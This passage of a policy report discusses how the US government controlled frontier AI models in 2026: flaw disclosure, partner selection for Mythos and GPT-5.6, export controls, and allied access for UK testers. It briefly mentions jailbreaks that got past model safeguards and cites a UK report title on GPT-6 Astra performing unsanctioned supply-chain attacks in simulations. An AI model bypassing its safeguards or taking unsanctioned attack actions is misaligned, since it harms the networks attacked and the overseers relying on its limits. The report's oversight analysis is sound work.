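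The final Act kept the 24-hour deadline, although it lets the national teams delay forwarding a report for security reasons. The duty covers only flaws under attack, which answers part of the objection, since attackers already know about those. It doesn't answer the worry about intelligence services, because a flaw that one criminal gang is using may still work against thousands of foreign networks. The ban that the specialists asked for would also suit Gold Eagle, and the government could write it without revealing anything secret.

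### Publishing results about the model

Publication is the other way findings leave the government, and the United States has been publishing less. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the new order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays its account. The officials reportedly included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI was to keep testing and sharing its results inside the government.

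Security is a real reason for some secrecy. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker might learn from a detailed report which model to use and which tasks it does best, and the report might also reveal parts of the classified benchmark. Even a headline score may be sensitive for a model that only its developer and the government have used.

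This is a much stronger reason to leave out details and delay a report until release than to publish nothing. For example, UK AISI's public evaluation of Mythos Preview warned poorly defended businesses without explaining how to carry out an attack.

If CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot judge whether its testing serves safety. A member of Congress cannot tell whether CAISI found a serious problem, whether the developer fixed it, or whether the testers spent their time on something else. A foreign government has no results to compare with its own. Honest testers also have no way to show that their work differs from an intelligence service's.

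The pause has not been complete. By August, findings from a joint CAISI and UK AISI evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, were public. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Kimi K3 was well below the newest frontier models at hacking but above GLM-5.2. Publishing these findings makes sense, since anyone can download the model. But if American testers discuss the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones, other countries will reasonably see the results as advertising.

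Officials reportedly finished the framework in August, which would seem to remove the stated reason for the pause. Cairncross left in November. *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is to do the job until the Senate confirms a successor. For now, the country's intelligence chief also runs the office whose former director helped silence the country's civilian tester. It is unclear whether the pause still applies.

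### Two hundred flaws

Suppose testers receive a model on 1 March and by 30 March have confirmed 200 distinct flaws in three widely used programs. The government follows the reversed rule suggested above, under which reports go to the programs' makers unless an agency objects.

| Outcome | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The maker already knew | 14 |
| Disclosed within seven business days | 170 |
| Disclosed after a delay of up to 30 days | 10 |
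| An agency asked to keep it and the board refused | 4 |
| Kept, with a review after three months | 2 |

Even the 170 flaws that are disclosed promptly take a long time to repair. Sixty are in a library that two volunteers maintain. They can fix five a week, so they need twelve weeks, just within the 90 days that Google's Project Zero, a well-known team that looks for software flaws, gives a maker before it publishes. The testers can help by sending the worst flaws first and attaching a suggested patch to each. If they sent all 60 at once, unranked, the most dangerous one might not be fixed until June.

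Six of the ten delayed flaws are in remote-access software that several ministries use, and their staff want ten days to change some settings before the flaws become public. The other four are in an old industrial controller whose maker has closed, so nobody can write a patch. CISA uses the time to find the operators and show them how to disconnect the device from the internet. Each delay has a named official and an end date, because a delay without an end date would amount to retention.

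An intelligence agency asks to keep six more vulnerabilities secret. The testers run the search ten more times with fresh copies of the model, and four of the six turn up in at least seven runs each. The model's partners will probably find those four within days of receiving it on 31 March, so the board refuses to let the agency keep them. The other two turn up once each. They are in a feature that a hostile intelligence service uses heavily and hardly anyone at home has switched on, and the board lets the agency keep them. In June the testers repeat the search with the best open-weight model. It finds one of the two, and the government discloses that vulnerability the same week. The other comes up for review again in September.

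Reasonable people could disagree with the board about those two flaws. Even at RAND's old rate there was an 11% chance that somebody else would find at least one within a year. An auditor's job is to establish that the board made the decision openly and on the evidence it had. For that, the record of each flaw needs:

- a timestamped fingerprint of the report, made on the day the testers confirmed the flaw
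- the model version and the test session that produced it
- the name of everyone who saw the details, with dates
- who asked for a delay or for retention, the reasons, the votes and the end date
- when the maker heard and when a patch came out
- any operational use

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes completely. The testers can give the hash to an outsider in March without revealing the flaw. When they show the auditor the report in September, the auditor recomputes the hash and, if it matches the one from March, knows that nobody has rewritten the report. According to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, Anthropic did something similar in April, using hashes in place of the details of Mythos Preview findings still under embargo, with the first disclosures due from July. A tester should add a random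 number to each file before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.

Hashes cannot reveal a flaw that somebody left off the list, so the auditor has to compare the list with the complete test logs. If the logs contain 230 confirmed flaws and the list has 200, someone needs to account for the other 30. The auditor also has to check the dates. If an operator opened a report on 12 March and the board did not meet until 26 March, the agency could use the flaw for two weeks without approval to keep it.

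Most of this record has to stay secret while flaws remain unpatched, but the five totals in the table can be published because an attacker learns nothing useful from a count. In 2018, Sean Sullivan, an adviser at the security company F-Secure, told SecurityWeek that the public should know how many flaws governments disclose and how many they keep.

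## Choosing which companies receive a model early

A government can tell a software maker about a flaw, but the maker can find and fix many more if it has the model itself. Companies that write widely used software therefore have a good claim to early access. During 2026, the choice of which companies receive it moved from American AI developers towards the White House.

A government can give some firms an economic head start without using the model at all. Early access is worth money to the firms that get it. Officials who help choose those firms also learn which models are coming, how good they are and who will get them, and this information can move share prices. If officials can also delay a release, they can make a developer lose weeks of sales while its rivals keep selling.

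### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first companies to receive Mythos Preview. When it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

By 22 May, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic. Mozilla made 271 repairs to Firefox as a result of this work, and Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

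Repairs went more slowly when the people using the model did not own the code. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It and six security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious, and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, so more patches were probably coming. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

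Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the patching went faster largely because the companies were fixing their own code. An applicant's ability to repair the flaws it finds may therefore matter more than whether it has the best model.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, industries that the first group had not covered well. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but the expanded project had only about 200 partners.

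### The dispute over computing power

The expansion followed a disagreement with the White House. In late April Anthropic had wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials opposed this, and an unnamed official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which summarises both reports, says officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model for government users, which already included the NSA.

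The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic disputed this, and a spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Two newspapers separately reported the officials' opposition, so it is fairly well supported. It is much less clear whether computing power was short. Anthropic had a commercial reason to deny a shortage, and the officials may have been mistaken. About five weeks later, after what it called close collaboration with the government, the company announced twice as many new partners as officials had opposed adding. Capacity may have grown in the meantime, but a shortage evidently did not prevent the expansion.

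The worry about misuse was better supported. The Next Web reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release.

If officials did object because of computing power, they were limiting private defenders' access partly to protect the government's own supply. An agency that needs guaranteed capacity can pay to reserve it by contract, without keeping a hospital's software supplier off the list.

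### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had fewer. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

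The order came after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with White House officials that day. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, sold access to Anthropic's models and developed its own models. No public evidence suggests that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor, and the order also stopped its own sales of Fable 5. But if one company's private warning can lead to another's product being taken off the market, the system needs a way to check such warnings quickly.

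Anthropic says this warning did not justify the response. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but these claims are specific enough for others to check. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

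The government's concern was reasonable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so a complete failure of Fable's safeguards could have given the public a very capable hacking tool. An official who heard about a bypass on a Friday could not know by that evening how far it went. However, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that the US government was among those testing the safeguards in the weeks before release. Early access had not given officials an agreed way to judge a jailbreak, or assured the developer that a tested model could stay on sale.

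On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Bloomberg and described by Fortune (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access first. DW noted that the administration had not said how it would vet the organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

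### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. An unnamed source told Axios that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to start with a small group instead, because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

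OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with about 20 customers, whom it did not name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to Quartz (2026), Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The general release followed on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

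| Model | Restriction began | Who could use it meanwhile | Restriction eased | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | No customers | 1 July, for the public | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | No customers | 26 June, for selected US organisations | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 approved customers | 9 July, for the public | 13 |

Two or three weeks is a long delay for an AI model, though it would be short for a medicine. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that American laboratories had constantly been overtaking one another and that this competition drove their progress. A developer held back for 19 days could lose customers to a rival that released its model first. OpenAI argued that such restrictions keep the best tools from defenders as well as attackers.

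The delays matter to investors too. Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion and preparing to go public when the Commerce Department acted, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the new restrictions "hugely bearish" because investors might value AI laboratories less if officials can delay their best products. Anyone who knew about a restriction a day early could have profited by trading shares in the developers' suppliers, partners or listed competitors, though no public report suggests that an official did so.

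### Who approves the partners

Citing two unnamed people, CNBC reported in July that the government would approve future partner lists as well. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reproduces the report. One of the two people said that Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of which companies could use new models early. If so, an office set up to distribute patches would also control early access to the models used to find flaws.

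According to Quartz (2026), a White House official denied that the White House approves AI releases. The official said that companies deal with it voluntarily and that they alone decide when to release a model and how widely.

The denial was false for Mythos 5 in June, when Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to restore access. It is narrowly correct for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to a request and no published order compelled it, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products. CNBC's sources and the White House contradict each other about later partner lists, and no published document settles the matter. The June order lets developers "collaborate" with the government in choosing partners, which could mean anything from asking for its advice to waiting for its approval.

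Companies were still confused months later. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A company that does not know the admission rules will look for someone who knows the officials.

### The case for a short list

The defensive argument for giving only a few companies early access is strong when those companies make software. A fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it, including the maker's competitors. Banks and utilities have a somewhat weaker claim to early access because they mostly protect their own customers, but an attack on them could do great harm.

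Adding partners also adds risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an unauthorised person use its account. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one such breach is about 5% a month. With 200 it is 18%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. The open-source figures also suggest that having more people find flaws would not immediately produce more patches.

None of this shows that the first partners should be large companies. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named in April, and banks outside the programme had to defend themselves without the model. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The bank benefited as well as its customers, and a smaller bank might have needed the same help more.

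CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they could learn what the model was good at before smaller competitors did. Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models and could study a rival's. The public got Fable 5 nine weeks after the April announcement, and it blocked much of the hacking work that partners could do.

Smaller firms also have less to offer in return for early access. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm's article in WSGR Data Advisor, warns that officials may ask trusted partners to disclose sensitive information and keep working with the government. A company with 40 employees, without a large bank's legal department to negotiate these terms, may accept whatever it is offered or give up on early access.

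In October, Anthropic adopted a more open system, with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Glasswing's members moved into one of these levels. An application process is fairer than an invitation, but its fairness still depends on who judges the applications and how.

### Licensing in practice

Critics argue that the government now runs a licensing system, despite the order's promise not to create one. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the administration sets the standards a model must meet, decides who may have it early and determines when the public gets it. He believes these steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does. He warns that a president could secretly give one party's national committee a new model before an election, or hold back a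 developer while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

Those abuses are hypothetical, and Conner's organisation is a liberal think tank that opposes the administration on most things. He also accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos. But his argument is hard to dismiss because, without published rules, outsiders couldn't tell a security decision from a favour.

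In the government's defense, no law requires a developer to submit a model, and GPT-5.6 reached the public in 13 days. But a developer that refuses now has to consider what happened to Anthropic. On the day the controls were lifted, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access, staff to work with its testers and a significant amount of computing power. Anthropic said that some of this continued earlier work, so it did not make the promises only to get Fable 5 back. Still, it was not bargaining freely. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again.

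"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened in June to the most capable hacking models. In one respect a formal licence would have been better for developers, because it would normally come with stated conditions. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both pressing for fixed rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Sacks goes further and objects to any restriction on American models, because he thinks it risks losing the race with China, whose developers face no such limits.

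### Developers of open-weight models

No public evidence shows that the government exempts open-weight models from testing. The June order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, which is open-weight. However, officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers when they previewed the finished framework to selected companies in August, according to a Semafor report cited in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework.

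This exclusion affects safety as well as competition. A developer that has seen neither the framework nor the classified benchmark cannot tell whether its model is likely to be covered. It may release the model without asking, and nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Testing before release therefore matters most for the developers that officials reportedly left out.

A partner stage can work for these models too, as Z.ai showed with GLM-5.3. An American start-up could do the same, but it would need to know what the government expected. Otherwise, the larger laboratories have a commercial advantage only because they have read the rules.

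### Early models for national laboratories

In July, OpenAI promised in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) to give "trusted national-laboratory leaders" in the United States early access to selected models and features, so that they can prepare their experiments and computers. OpenAI does not specify which models this covers or how far ahead of the public the laboratories will get them, and the promise is not evidence that any laboratory has yet received an unreleased model.

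The rest of the commitment is mostly wider access to existing products, such as $4 million of coding tools for about 2,000 researchers. Early access of this kind is an openly declared economic and scientific head start. It is fairly easy to defend if the laboratories publish their results. It would be harder if a private company working with a laboratory could use the model to file patents before its competitors had access, or if access granted for superconductor research also served weapons work. Los Alamos, which works with OpenAI, designs nuclear weapons.

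### Rules that favour defence

The criteria for choosing partners should be public before anyone applies. After the model's general release, the government and developer should publish the names of the partners they chose and the reasons. They could withhold a name if it would point attackers to a vulnerable port or hospital, but they should still publish the reason. Officials who object to an applicant should do so in writing within a few days, so that they cannot block an applicant by not responding.

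Priority should depend on how much harm early access would prevent. A rough measure is the number of people an attack could seriously affect, multiplied by the share of serious flaws the applicant could fix before general release. Anthropic's estimate of 100 million people covers only the number affected. A threshold of 100 million would also exclude almost every water company, so it makes sense to count everyone who depends on a supplier's software and give the supplier early access.

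Partners should use the model only on software they maintain or run. They should not sell a new product based on it, or train a competing model on its answers, until everyone else can buy access. Some companies may decline because they find this too strict, which is acceptable if their main interest was commercial. Repairs to existing products must remain allowed, even though they help sales.

Officials who know a model's abilities, release date or partner list should not trade shares in AI developers, their suppliers or companies applying for early access until the information is public. American law already prohibits officials from using inside information for private profit, but prosecutors have to prove that the official used it, so a ban on trading is easier to enforce. The ban should also cover the President, because the main criminal law on conflicts of interest does not.

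The partners' exclusive period also needs an end date, perhaps 30 days after they receive the model, and any extension should be explained publicly. If the model is still too dangerous for general release by then, any company should be able to apply for access, so that the first partners do not keep their advantage indefinitely.

### Three applicants

Suppose three companies apply for early access to a model that partners will receive on 31 March and the public on 30 April. The first makes software for water pumps and has 40 employees. The second is a large bank that wants to use the model to check its payment systems and help its traders. The third is a security start-up that wants to build a scanning product, and one of its investors is a senior official's brother.

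| Applicant | People at risk | Share of flaws it can repair in time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump-software maker | 30 million | 50% | 15 million |
| Bank | 12 million | 75% | 9 million |
| Security start-up | 3 million | 10% | 0.3 million |

The pump-software maker gets the model first, even though it is the smallest business and has the fewest contacts in Washington. The score is crude because it doesn't reflect that losing clean water is worse than losing access to a bank account for a day, but accounting for that would only strengthen the pump-software maker's case. The bank gets access for its payment systems, through named accounts that its traders cannot use. Other banks with similar scores should get the model on the same day, because otherwise the government would be favoring one bank over its competitors.

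The start-up has to wait until 30 April because it cannot repair its clients' software and mostly wants an early product. The official with the family connection should take no part in the decision, although the application would fail on its score anyway.

The ranking depends heavily on who is available to make repairs. If the pump-software maker had only one engineer and could repair 10% of its flaws in time, its score would fall to 3 million and the bank would come first. Lending it enough engineers to repair 50% in time would add 12 million to its score, which is more than admitting the bank would add. The start-up could supply those engineers under contract. They would use the model through the pump-software maker's accounts and only on its code, and the start-up would still have to wait until 30 April to use the model for its own product.

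## Sharing access with allies

Officials who influence which companies get a model early can also influence which foreign governments get it. Until 2026 developers mostly made this decision, and they let both Britain and the United States test unreleased models. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished with them. Officials reportedly dropped the request within weeks, but the episode showed how much an ally's access depends on American consent.

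### The 2024 agreement and its joint tests

In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing. UK AISI summarises it as an agreement to test advanced models jointly, share research findings and access to models, and exchange staff. The two governments planned to start with at least one joint exercise on a model that was already public. Neither government owned the models, so sharing access depended on the developers' willingness to allow it.

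That autumn, with the developers' agreement, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. They published their findings in November and December 2024. The American team found that publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

The results for o1 were harder to interpret. It solved 45% of the American testers' 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tried. The British testers used 47 challenges, most of them private. At the level they called "apprentice", o1 solved 36%, compared with 46% for their best earlier model. The teams could have reached these opposite results without either making a mistake, because they used different challenges and a model may have seen public ones during training. But a government with only one of the results would have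 been too confident in it.

The two institutes continued to cooperate after the change of administration in Washington and after both were renamed. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which they could test without anyone's permission because the model is free for anyone to download.

### A network that shares methods

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. For that meeting, American, British and Singaporean testers ran a joint exercise on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had already published. A later exercise, which UK AISI described in July 2025, looked at how to test AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information.

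The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it met in Seoul to continue its work on best practice for evaluations. This work is useful because Canada's institute can learn little from a result produced by Singapore's if the two measure different things. But the network mainly produces shared methods and lists of open questions, and membership does not appear to give a government any right to use an unreleased model.

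### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had released a model without first submitting it to the British testers. In its announcement, Anthropic limited access to "a set of US organisations" and promised to work with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

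Anthropic's reported withholding of Mythos 5.1 from UK testers at first looked like the company's own decision. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. However, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the filters that block hacking turned off.

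On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June.

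*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The senior official also gave Politico another reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

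On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. After all three had launched, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test the new models. An institute can test a released model as an ordinary customer, but it gets the same refusals as everyone else, and the developer can no longer fix problems before release.

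The order of events is uncertain. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) dates the request to late September and places Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5.1 after it. That order cannot be right, because Anthropic had launched the model without the British testers more than three weeks earlier. Either the White House made its request earlier than reported, or Anthropic first held the model back for some other reason, perhaps as part of the rollout it was coordinating with the government.

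The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed course. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays that access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had returned after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, but the other accounts describe a request. The Straits Times noted that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal, so at first the only public evidence for it was one newspaper's report.

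UK AISI's publications since then suggest that the report was right. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), released on 1 December, describes tests of OpenAI's newer model with its hacking safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer could not have run. The summary does not specify whether the work on GPT-6.2 Astra took place before release, but the institute's study of monitoring, published a day later, drew on tests of unreleased models since May. Early access has therefore probably resumed, at least for some models. It is less clear whether British testers now start on the same day as American ones or have to wait. Without published terms, the same office could make the same request again.

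### Security, bargaining or ownership

Taken at face value, the request was for American officials to get a new model first, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems, and for allies to get it afterwards. The handling of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with this reading, since federal officials and UK AISI both examined it before release.

The restriction on Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain in this way. A set of American organisations was using the model from 1 September, and it could have leaked from any of them, so keeping it from a friendly government's testers at that point did little to protect American networks. The request also had no known deadline, although officials could have asked for a fixed period if they needed time to make repairs. The restriction ended 40 days after the model's launch, reportedly because of a British minister's lobbying and not because American repairs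 were complete.

Washington may have been using access to win concessions from Britain, but this explanation has the least evidence behind it. The two governments did disagree about regulation. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had told the United Nations that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, while Trump argued that American developers should largely police themselves. The two men met in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. But no account of the dispute mentions an American demand. Britain may have conceded something privately, but it made no visible concession, and on the day after the reported reversal Narayan was due to say in a speech that the frontier laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves.

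The remaining explanation is that the administration regards frontier models as American assets and wants to decide which foreigners may use them. The phrase "Because they're American companies" fits this explanation better than it fits one about the schedule for repairs. According to Kommersant, Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The request also followed a summer in which the government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the approval of partner lists described by CNBC's unnamed sources applied to OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, as well as to Glasswing.

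The explanation that best fits the facts is that the United States regards access to the models as its own to grant, although it probably also sincerely wanted to secure American systems first. The reversal is consistent with this, because a government that controls access can still choose to share it. This matters to Britain because the United States could withdraw permission at any time, whereas a restriction meant only to allow time for repairs would end once they were done.

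Keeping a model from UK AISI under this policy also meant that the United States did without the larger of the two civilian testing teams. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, while UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and, by its own account, priority access to top models.

### Brussels and other capitals

The European Commission reached an agreement on access to Mythos in June 2026, the same month that American export controls cut off foreign users of Mythos 5. An agreement with a developer therefore gives a foreign authority access only as long as the US government allows it.

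Unlike Britain, the Commission has the legal power to require a developer to open a model for evaluation, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that put those models on the European market, so European law is strongest for models that Europeans can already buy or soon will be able to. It probably doesn't reach a model that goes only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 did at launch.

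Other allies depend more on goodwill. Jones reports that Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called an earlier Mythos model "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers", but concern about a model does not secure access to it. Some organisations in allied countries received Mythos Preview when Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries in June. That access may have protected a power company in one of those countries while its government learned nothing about the model. When Mythos 5.1 launched, it was not available to anyone in Canada, Japan or Australia.

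Meanwhile, the allied institutes have been making agreements with one another. In May 2026, UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on best practice in evaluation and to share research findings. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June. Japan shares methods with both through the international network. These arrangements help a country test a model well once it has one, but they cannot supply the model because none of the parties controls it.

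### What an ally can offer

A country with its own frontier developer could trade early access to its models for early access to American ones. Few allies can do this. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in Britain, is American-owned. An ally that can't make this trade has to offer something else, and what it can offer depends on how it shares the work with the American government.

| Design | What the ally offers | How a government could cheat | How that would show |
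|---|---|---|---|
| Same day for both | Skilled testers, computing power, and reports that go to the developer at once | The ally's spies borrow its testers' accounts, or the home government has the ally given a weaker version | Requests outside the test plan; unequal scores when both teams run the same tasks |
| Home country first, with a capped delay | Patience, and secrecy about the model in the meantime | The home government starts the clock late or keeps extending the delay | The developer's record of first government use; extensions with no written reason |
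| Tests divided by expertise | A skill or type of data that the home country lacks | A team does shallow work, or keeps its most useful finding | Known flaws missing from its report; different results when another team repeats a sample |
| Each accepts the other's results | Relief for the developer from a second round of tests | A tester approves weak work to attract developers or please an ally | Repeat tests that disagree; accidents involving approved models |

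Same-day access suits an ally with a strong institute, because both teams can report flaws to the developer while there is still time to fix them. American officials have reason to be cautious, since Britain's signals intelligence staff reportedly had access to Mythos Preview through UK AISI. An ally's spies may therefore also use an account that Washington approves for a civilian tester. Both countries need a firewall between their testers and their intelligence agencies, but American officials would find it hard to insist on one in London while the NSA has none that anybody can inspect.

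A capped delay gives the home country only the time it says it needs. The ally should get access automatically on the agreed date unless the home government asks for an extension in writing. The September request lacked this safeguard. Its wording was "until the review is finished", so the ally could not tell whether the wait would be ten days or three months.

Dividing the tests among allies saves time. CAISI might run the weapons design tests, which require American secrets, while UK AISI attacks the safeguards and a Japanese team looks for jailbreaks in Japanese. A small country can take part if it is strong in one area. The danger is that nobody checks what each team missed. Before testing starts, the developer can plant a few flaws without telling the testers what they are. If a team finds none of five planted flaws, the other teams should not rely on the rest of its report.

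Accepting each other's test results goes furthest, because the second country may not need access to the model at all. Governments already do this for ordinary security products such as smart cards and firewalls. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, each member country accepts certificates issued by approved bodies in other member countries, and countries with no certification body can join simply to use those certificates. But in 2014 the members limited automatic recognition mostly to the less demanding levels of evaluation. They were less willing to trust one another's results for difficult products, and a new frontier model is among the hardest products to evaluate.

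Britain has the most to offer under any of these designs. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham is opening up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The latest budget also put another £500 million into a package that covers testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that the institute was a "global asset", according to a transcript in the MP Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). If several allies rely on one institute, Washington has fewer foreign accounts to worry about, but those allies will want to know what happens to them if Washington cuts the institute off again.

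But Britain wants more from the models than test results. Butcher reports that the government plans to use frontier AI to defend its departments against cyberattacks. That would give Britain the kind of defensive head start American officials wanted for themselves. Britain should ask for it openly, with separate accounts for the defenders.

### A 30-day window for three allies

Delay matters to allies because attackers are already using AI. Burnham told the committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

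Suppose the American government gets a model on 1 March and the developer's partners get it on 31 March. A large ally with its own institute needs 20 days with the model to find and fix the worst flaws in its government's systems. A medium-sized ally has fewer specialists and needs 40 days. A small ally has nobody who can run the model, so it waits for the large ally's warnings, which arrive ten days after the large ally starts work. The small ally then needs 25 days to install the fixes.

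From 31 March, many more people have the model, and one of them may misuse or leak it. An ally therefore counts as exposed on each day from that date until it finishes its repairs. The table compares same-day access with a 14-day delay. The last column gives the result if allies must wait until the partners' date.

| | Same day | Delay of 14 days | Wait for partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and medium-sized allies start | 1 March | 15 March | 31 March |
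| Large ally finishes | 21 March | 4 April | 20 April |
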